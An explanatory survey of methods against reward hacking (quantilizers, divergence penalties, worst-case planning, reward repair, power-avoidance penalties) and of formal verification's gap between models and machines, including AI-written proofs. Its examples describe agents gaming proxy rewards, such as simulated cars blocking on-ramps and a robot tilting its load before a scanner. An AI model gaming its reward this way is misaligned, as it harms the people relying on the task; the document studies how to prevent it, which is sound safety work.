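The tests used a small grid called Lavaland. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square and had no feature that identified lava. Robots that used the inference still entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. All methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

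The method has no bound on regret, and it helps only if the rewards the robot considers possible include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that were weighted sums of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies a designer could write, as long as the inference remains feasible. A more basic objection is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this.

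Designers can also write a separate proxy for each training environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The paper assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the probabilities of the proxies given the true reward multiply. A proxy for a building with wet concrete could therefore resolve uncertainty about the true reward that remained after the first proxy.

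### Choosing at random among the good options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which suits designers who trust people's usual behaviour more than they trust the proxy. The system ranks actions by expected proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take (*New paper*, a 2015 summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked).

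Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution, and let Q(a) be its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes the remaining ones at most 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

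The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the reference distribution, whichever actions are harmful. Suppose somebody is knocked over on one in 100,000 of the routes that people take, at a cost of 1. The expected cost under the reference distribution is then 0.00001, and with q = 0.01 the robot's expected cost is at most 0.001. A robot that maximised the proxy might choose the harmful route every time, at an expected cost of 1.

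A smaller q gives a better proxy score and a weaker limit. If the scores have a standard normal distribution, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average proxy score | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.01 |

Each tenfold increase in the permitted cost brings a smaller improvement than the last. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit the cost in this way. A quantilizer is also unlikely to delegate its work to a system that maximises the proxy, provided that such delegation is rare under the reference distribution.

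The bound applies to a single draw. If the robot draws separately for each of T decisions, a sequence of actions can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the reference policy. With q = 0.01, three decisions multiply the limit by a million, so a sequence with an expected cost of 0.00001 under the reference policy gets a useless limit of 10. This matters when harm comes from a combination of ordinary steps, such as putting a parcel on the stairs and then switching off the light. Even if each decision has its own separate cost, the limits add up, so 1,000 decisions with a limit of 0.001 each have a combined limit of 1.

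Drawing a plan for the whole day at once keeps the factor at 1/q but leaves little room for improvement. If a day's score is the sum of 100 independent scores, the top 1% of days beat the average by only 0.27 standard deviations per decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems and shows that an algorithm can find the policy in polynomial time, so computation is not the main obstacle.

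*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Watching people may not be enough, because designers would have to observe about 300,000 routes without an accident to be 95% confident that at most one route in 100,000 is harmful.

The guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. A human courier may hold doors open for people, for example, which the proxy doesn't count. Such benefits can mask serious harms in the average. If k is the average hidden loss in the demonstrations and no action has a hidden benefit above b, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

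k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.00001, q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.001 to about 9.9. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, either imitating people or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. On all three, quantilizers got a higher true reward than agents that maximised the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, and not strictly even there, because the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and imitated them imperfectly.

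### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

A penalty on divergence from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, also keeps a system near trusted behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives the right penalty from the assumption that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

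Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ_ref(s, a) be the same share for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

A policy that never does anything the reference policy never does then has a guaranteed minimum true reward. A short derivation shows why:

1. Rescale the true reward R and the proxy R̂ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.
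2. Because their correlation is r, we can write R̂ = rR + √(1 − r²) N. The error N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with R, all under the reference policy.
3. Under a new policy π, the average of N can change, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √χ².
4. Taking averages under π and solving for the true reward gives

E_π[R] ≥ ( E_π[R̂] − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r

Since the reference policy has an average of 0, any policy for which the right-hand side is positive is certain to improve on it. In the original units, with σ the standard deviation of the proxy, the designer should therefore maximise

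proxy reward − σ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

This solves the problem of the mirror, whose reward the network overestimated. The error had size 1 and occurred in one millionth of the logged steps, so the factor σ√(1 − r²) is about 0.001. A robot that stays at the mirror has a χ² of about a million, which makes the penalty about 1 and cancels its proxy reward of 1 per step. If the reception desk accounts for half of the log, a robot that stays there has a χ² of 1 and a penalty of only 0.001, so its score is 0.899. But the designer has to know r, and if the log happened to miss the mirror, they would estimate r = 1 and set the penalty to zero.

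The more familiar KL divergence is much less sensitive than χ² to rare behaviour. If a policy spends 1% of its time on something that the reference policy does one billionth of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.15, while χ² is about 100,000. A KL penalty can therefore fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

It also matters whether the penalty compares action probabilities or the states that a policy visits. For example, a reference policy might move along a very long corridor by stepping left or right with equal probability. A policy that steps right 51% of the time has a KL divergence from it of only 0.0002 per step. But after 10,000 steps, its chance of being more than 300 steps to the right of its start is about 16%, compared with 0.13% for the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward. The two kinds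 of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Visited states are harder to compare than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate χ². They tested five tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In the traffic simulator, for example, a few automated cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic. They learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs:

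| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
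| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Comparing visited states and actions made the biggest difference in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step can add up to a dangerous blood sugar level. The advantage of χ² over KL is smaller and less consistent. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best result, −10.24. These figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each case, which a designer without the true reward can't find this way.

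### Planning for the worst reward in a set

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula is a lower bound on the true reward, and the actual worst case can be better. In April 2026 Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst case exactly. Their method considers the set 𝓡 of all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and solves

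max over π of [ min over R in 𝓡 of E_π[R] ]

It is as if an opponent saw the policy and then chose the most damaging true reward that still fitted the assumption. With the same rescaling as before, the opponent's best choice leaves the policy with

r E_π[R̂] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[R̂]²)

The term E_π[R̂]² appears because part of the policy's departure from the reference goes into raising the proxy reward. The opponent can exploit only the rest. For r = 0.8 and a proxy reward one standard deviation above the reference policy's, the two formulas compare as follows:

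| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both reach zero at the same divergence, so the same policies are certain to beat the reference policy under either one, but the best of those policies can differ.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five tasks, where it had a better worst-case return than the earlier method and a competitive true reward. Part of the improvement came from training the discriminator for longer. When they also trained the earlier method's discriminator for longer, that method spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never visits. Accurate estimates need a lot of data, however. The part of their error bound that depends on the number of samples n shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

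The worst-case figures leave out the most dangerous behaviour. If the reference policy never visits a situation, the assumption doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be there. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded runs that reached such situations and reported separately how much time the policies spent in them.

A policy designed for every reward in a large set may also be too cautious. Liu and colleagues offer a second version that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. The worst-case weights show a designer which feature the policy neglects. This version did best when the opponent could use only those features, but lost some of its advantage when the true reward included others. Both versions need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and chose between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task, and they say there is no principled way to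 choose it yet.

### Trusting a reward less where estimates disagree

Another approach is to look for signs that the reward is wrong in a particular situation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) uses disagreement among several networks that estimate the value of the same action, and disagreement among people who rate it. The more disagreement there is, the less the reward counts in training. If three people all rate an action 0.7, its reward counts more than if they rate it 1, 1 and 0.1, although the average is the same.

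The method assumes that the average size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the two disagreements. Singha proves that discounting rewards in this way preserves the contraction property of value learning. This means each update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together, so learning settles on a single solution. The proof doesn't show that this solution is good under the true reward.

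In grid worlds, the method reduced reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6%, and it kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings. But the ratings came from three simulated annotators, and real people may all make the same mistake. For example, if they all judge a delivery from the same misleading camera angle, they will agree on the wrong rating. The networks all learn from the same rewards, so they may also come to agree about a loophole once the agent has exploited it often enough.

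### Repairing the proxy with feedback

A proxy may need correcting in only a few situations. In October 2025 Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, introduced a method that keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g from people's preferences:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Each round has four steps:

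1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g to fit all the answers so far.

The method assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(run 2) − R(run 1)))

Suppose the proxy gives 12 to a run in which the robot tilts its load in front of a scanner, and 10 to an honest run. The formula predicts that a person will prefer the honest run only 12% of the time. Lowering the tilting run's score to 7 raises this to 95%. Raising the honest run's score to 15 would fit a person's choice of the honest run equally well, but the method is biased toward lowering the worse run's score, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high somewhere. It is also biased toward keeping g small on pairs the proxy already ranks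 correctly. Both biases weaken over time in case they are wrong.

The regret guarantee covers a version that explores when its reference and current policies would provide too little information. Its total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's preferences follow the formula above. If the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, it also assumes finitely many states and actions.

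Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a simpler version without the extra exploration, so this guarantee doesn't apply to their results. They prove that once this version's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires noiseless preferences based on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, but the experiments used noisy simulated preferences based on total reward.

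The experiments covered the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with three training runs each. The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy on all four. The method matched or beat every alternative by the end and usually needed far fewer comparisons. It worked even when the reference policy acted at random. But on the insulin task, training on the final repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made the policy worse, so the reward still contained some errors that stronger optimisation could exploit.

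### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

If designers can correct a reward later, it is especially important that the agent does nothing irreversible in the meantime. Alex Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes *attainable utility preservation* for this purpose. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. A robot that spilled paint over the corridor would be less able to pursue any goal that requires a clean floor, so the penalty would apply even if nobody had thought of paint.

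The method assumes that an agent that remains able to pursue many goals also remains able to pursue the right one. In Turner's experiments, randomly generated goals were enough to make agents cautious and still effective, first in small grid worlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. But some harm doesn't affect what an agent can do later. The parcel robot can't see inside a box, so breaking the glassware in it may not change the robot's ability to pursue any goal that depends on what it can observe. Turner also says the thesis offers no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

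### What the methods assume and what they give up

| Method | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The proxy works well in the training environment | Good options that are unfamiliar |
| Quantilizers | Hidden costs are small on average under the reference distribution | The very best options, especially over many steps |
| Divergence penalties | The proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy | Improvements that need unusual behaviour |
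| Worst-case planning | The true reward lies in a known set | Reward in more likely cases, if the set is too large |
| Uncertainty discounting | Large errors come with disagreement | Real rewards that people or networks disagree about |
| Reward repair | People can tell better runs from worse ones | People's time, and the results of early runs on a faulty reward |
| Attainable utility preservation | Keeping many goals within reach keeps the right one within reach | Plans that change a lot |

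The loss in performance varies widely, even for the same method. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks, training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement over the reference policy was possible. Training with a χ² penalty on visited states and actions achieved 84% of that improvement in the traffic task and 86% in insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where much better policies presumably behave very differently from the reference policy.

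Reward repair could reduce this loss, but a policy has to exploit the faulty reward before anyone can correct it. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a building where the first mistake could injure someone. In such a building, the designers could keep a divergence penalty and relax it as the repaired proxy improves. If repairs raised the correlation r from 0.8 to 0.95, the factor √(1 − r²) would fall from 0.60 to 0.31, so roughly half the penalty would be enough.

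## Guarantees that allow for the difference between model and machine

If a robot's first mistake could injure someone, its designer would like a proof that it won't hurt anyone. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the robot, which the physical robot matches only approximately. In the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued about whether a proof can guarantee anything about a machine. Researchers have since found ways to account for the mismatch between description and machine in the proof itself.

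### Whether a proof can reach the machine

Program verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires. McCarthy (1989) writes in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing (in 1948) and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, later wrote that every consequence of running a program follows, in principle, from its text by deduction alone.

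The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, replied that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what a program will do is not even a theoretical possibility. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a summary of the argument by three critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young. Fetzer accepted it, provided that step 1 described the view of verification's supporters:

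1. Program verification aims to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of a program.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which a machine can execute.
3. Trying to guarantee reliability where no guarantee exists therefore gains little and may do much harm.

Fetzer's reason for step 2 is that a computer is a physical system of causes and effects. We know how such systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty, whereas a proof about abstract objects can be conclusive.

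Many supporters of verification denied that they had the aim in step 1. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and colleagues called it a straw man, because researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's account, so it was a straw man only if Hoare's position was a straw man. Bevier, Smith and Young described verification as a physical science that aims to make highly accurate predictions.

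They also thought that step 2 exaggerates the gap. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding Boolean function, but it comes close enough that the difference doesn't matter. They argued that if nobody could reason mathematically about the gate, physical science would be impossible too.

*Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, gives a shorter reply. Verification compares a program with a specification, and some specifications are true whatever happens, such as "the robot moves or it does not". Every program provably meets that specification, even on real hardware. This refutes step 2 if taken literally, but a useful specification has to exclude something that the hardware might do.

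Ardis and colleagues objected to step 3, arguing that the same reasoning would condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that he did not consider verification useless and only wanted people to stop pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

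That is close to Barwise's own view. Barwise thought that many people on the other side confused a mathematical model with the thing it models. If we keep the two apart, a guarantee about a machine has this form:

1. The model meets the specification.
2. The machine behaves like the model.
3. Therefore the machine meets the specification.

A proof can establish the first line, but usually only evidence can support the second. Barwise points out that this is true of all applied mathematics, and that models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work. Fetzer was therefore right that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a machine does, but this is no reason to give up on proofs.

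A more practical problem is that the second line is often false, because machines round numbers and wheels slip. We can replace it with the weaker claim that the machine stays within some distance δ of the model. The model must then meet the specification with at least δ to spare.

### Two kinds of soundness

Neural networks show what happens when a proof ignores the difference. Suppose the robot's network looks at a camera image and gives one score to "blocked" and another to "clear". Let f(x) be the first score minus the second for an image x, and let x⋆ be a photograph of a blocked corridor. The designers want the network to recognise the obstacle even if every pixel changes slightly:

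f(x) ≥ 0 for every image x within a distance ε of x⋆

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It is *sound* if everything it claims to have proved is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of this:

- *Theoretical soundness* means that the proved inequality holds for the network as a mathematical function, calculated with real numbers.
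- *Practical soundness* means that it holds for every output the deployed network could produce, with that machine's rounding and any order of operations it might use.

A deployed network can have several possible outputs for one image because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in the common 64-bit format. Just above 2⁵³, the numbers in this format are 2 apart, so a machine that adds first rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and ends up with 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

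Many verifiers use interval bounds. They replace each number with a lower and an upper limit and carry both through the calculation, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Here is what this gives for the example:

| Order of operations | Machine's result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Both intervals contain the true answer, so the method is theoretically sound. But if the verifier subtracts first and the machine adds first, the verifier will certify that the result is exactly 1 when the machine produces 0.

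Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Interval bounds always contain the real-number result, whatever order the verifier adds the numbers in. They also contain the machine's result if the machine always uses one order and the verifier uses the same one. But if the machine may use any order, there are inputs and verifier orders for which the bounds miss a possible output. The verifier could get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the lowest output, but that order is hard to find. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce it, and even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 different ways. The more elaborate bounds in other verifiers fail too, because for a simple sum they reduce to intervals.

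To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues modified a network that reads handwritten digits. The modified versions reacted to the precision or order of the arithmetic, so they worked normally on some computers, but on others their accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images, none of which a practically sound verifier should have certified.

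| What the network reacted to | Set-ups that certified no image |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The precision networks misbehaved on ordinary settings, and no verifier detected this. The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight computing environments tested, so the danger the verifiers missed in that version was arguably only theoretical.

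These networks were designed to deceive, but the earlier *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that ordinary trained networks have a milder form of the problem. Jia and Rinard dimmed images until a verifier could only just certify them, then searched nearby for images that the deployed network misclassified. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered five ways of running the network and two sets of images. The misclassified images lie very close to the boundary between two classes, so they would rarely occur by chance, and they matter most when an adversary chooses the input.

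### Bounds that include rounding

One precaution is to prove slightly more than is promised, for example by proving the property for changes of up to 0.1 and promising it only up to 0.09999. This works only if the margin is larger than a proven bound on the error that rounding causes. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen without such a bound guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor.

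Standard error analysis provides such a bound for a sum of n numbers. If the machine rounds each addition to the nearest available number, then in any order

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the right-hand side is about 4, so the result could lie anywhere between −3 and 5. This range is very wide, but it includes both 0 and 1. A verifier that used it would decline to certify the sum as positive, which is the correct decision.

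For more ordinary numbers the bound is much tighter. If a neuron adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 10, the error in a 32-bit format is at most about 0.0006, well within a margin of 0.01 in the neuron's output. But in a deep network each layer passes its errors on to the next, so the bounds may grow until they exceed any realistic margin.

The bound also has to match the program that runs the network. Jia and Rinard point out that some fast methods for calculating a layer use different operations and produce larger errors, and that some chips use lower-precision numbers. They recommend stating which implementations each verifier's results cover. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to require strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

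Another solution is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't matter. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one step, say 0.001, so addition is exact unless the total becomes too large to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error is at most half a step each time.

Jia and Rinard describe a related method that removes the error altogether. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of 0.01 and all weights are multiples of 0.1, every correct sum is a multiple of 0.001. If the machine's error never exceeds 0.0004, a computed sum of 0.7343 must come from a true sum of 0.734, the only multiple close enough. Rounding to the nearest 0.001 therefore recovers the exact answer, so the machine's result matches the one assumed in the proof. However, the network can use only coarse numbers, and researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

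### Keeping two systems within a stated distance

Besides rounding errors, a moving robot has wheels that slip and motors that respond late, and each error affects the next step. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (2007), Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation, a way to bound the combined effect.

Let x be a state of the model and y a state of the machine. A relation between the two sets of states is an approximate bisimulation with precision δ if every related pair x and y meets three conditions:

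1. What an observer sees in x and in y differs by at most δ.
2. If the model can go from x to x′, the machine can go from y to some y′ that is related to x′.
3. If the machine can go from y to y′, the model can go from x to some x′ that is related to y′.

If the model and the machine start in related states, for every run of the machine the model has a run that stays within δ of it for ever. With δ = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation, which computer scientists use to show that two systems behave identically.

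Suppose the robot drives along a corridor beside an open stairwell and must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the edge. It tries to keep a distance g, and at each step it corrects a fifth of the difference. In the model, its distance x changes exactly as planned, while in the real corridor, the distance y also has an error e of up to 1 centimetre per step:

x′ = 0.8x + 0.2g

y′ = 0.8y + 0.2g + e, with |e| ≤ 0.01

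Subtracting one line from the other gives

|x′ − y′| ≤ 0.8 |x − y| + 0.01

If the two distances differ by at most 0.05 metres now, they differ by at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05 metres after the next step. So the relation "x and y differ by at most 0.05" is an approximate bisimulation with δ = 0.05.

Suppose a proof shows that the model always stays at least 0.6 metres from the edge. The real robot then stays at least 0.55 metres away, which meets the requirement. If the model came as close as 0.53 metres, its signal temporal logic score would be only 0.03. This is less than δ, so the proof would not guarantee that the robot meets the requirement.

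The result depends on the correction at each step. Without it, errors of 1 centimetre could add up to 10 metres in 1,000 steps, and no fixed δ would hold for ever.

"Always safe" is not a robust objective when transition probabilities may be wrong, because a tiny error in one can allow a fall that the model excludes. The guarantee here can still cover an endless run because it rests on the assumption that no single step goes wrong by more than a centimetre. If one wheel hits a wet patch and slips by 20 centimetres, the two distances could differ by up to 24 centimetres, and the robot might be too close to the edge.

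Only measurements can support the limit of 1 centimetre. If 10,000 independent test steps all stay within it, the designers can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 steps in 10,000 exceed it. That is good evidence, but it still allows for many violations over a year of driving. Fetzer's point therefore applies to the assumed size of the error, but no longer to the claim that the machine matches its model exactly.

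### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

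The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty. For a policy π, a set 𝓦 of possible world models and a permitted risk p, the verifier could have to show that

P_W(π violates the specification) ≤ p, for every W in 𝓦

This does not require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally. The system could even propose a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and people would only need to trust the program that checks the proof.

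The main objection is that world models are never exact. A chip behaves much like its mathematical description because its makers designed it to, but no one designed people, weather or slush to fit a model. The difference between model and world is therefore likely to be much larger than in Fetzer's case, and harder to measure.

One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact if the true behaviour lies somewhere within the set 𝓦. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and must be able to stop within 0.5 metres. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ measures the grip of its wheels and g is now the acceleration due to gravity:

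| Floor | Grip μ | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry carpet | 0.8 | 0.06 m |
| Smooth, slightly damp tile | 0.3 | 0.17 m |
| Slush | 0.05 | 1.02 m |

If the designers allow every value of μ from 0.3 to 0.8, the proof has to cover braking distances of up to 0.17 metres, and nobody needs to know the exact grip of each floor. But if the designers overlooked winter slush, which can lower μ below 0.3, the proof does not hold on a slushy floor.

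Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a safer mode when observations contradict the world model. A robot that detects slush in the entrance hall could slow to 0.5 metres per second, which would cut its braking distance there to about 0.25 metres. This works only if slowing down is safe and the robot detects the slush early enough to slow down before it has to brake for a person.

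A planner that searches for the best plan in an inexact model tends to find plans that do better in the model than on the machine, just as strong optimisation finds errors in a reward. The more capable the planner, the worse this problem becomes. Requiring the guarantee to hold for every model in the set prevents the planner from exploiting differences between those models, but the planner can still exploit something that all of them leave out.

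The specification is difficult too. "Stay below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person" requires a model of distances and speeds, while "do not harm anyone" would require a model of human bodies and minds. The approach therefore seems much more realistic for systems with narrow tasks than for a general assistant that gives advice on anything.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work of this kind under the name Safeguarded AI. Of the three parts, the verifier has advanced furthest, because AI systems can now write very long proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing good models and assumptions.

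### What the proofs of 2026 cover

The largest recent example concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

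According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a program called Rocq checked them.

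OpenNET's *Anthropic Is Developing a Technique for the Formal Verification of Existing Software with AI* (2026, in Russian) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed. Where the code needed such a fix, the proof covers the corrected program, so it does not protect anyone still running the old one.

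In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model here is a description of a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The processor follows its mathematical description | Radiation flips a bit in memory |
| Linux behaves as the model describes | The operating system has a bug |
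| The program runs as a single thread | An application calls the library from several threads at once |
| Execution starts at one of the tested entry points | An application uses another function of the library |
| Rocq accepts only valid proofs | The core of Rocq has a bug |

The proofs also don't show that the output is right. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time without crashing and still meet the specification.

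The list of assumptions doesn't include the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, because the proofs are about the instructions themselves. Fetzer wrote in 1988 that assembly language, a readable form of these instructions, does not lend itself to verification. He later conceded that this might be literally false, but maintained that assembly programs are no easier to verify than others.

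A library compiled for another kind of processor needs a separate proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the entire run of a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) went beyond proving the absence of crashes. Its AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including that an attacker can't impersonate a user during key exchange. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or about 0.4% of the total, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. A computer can check everything else. An error in the trusted lines could make a valid proof misleading, and only people can find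 it, by comparing those lines with the real processor and with what users need.

Proofs about machine instructions could also help with neural networks. The instructions fix the precision of the arithmetic and, on a single thread, the order of additions, both of which the verifiers tested by Szász and colleagues missed. A proof about the compiled program that runs the robot's network could therefore be practically sound. For now, the library proofs cover only single-threaded programs, but large networks usually run on graphics processors that perform thousands of operations at once.
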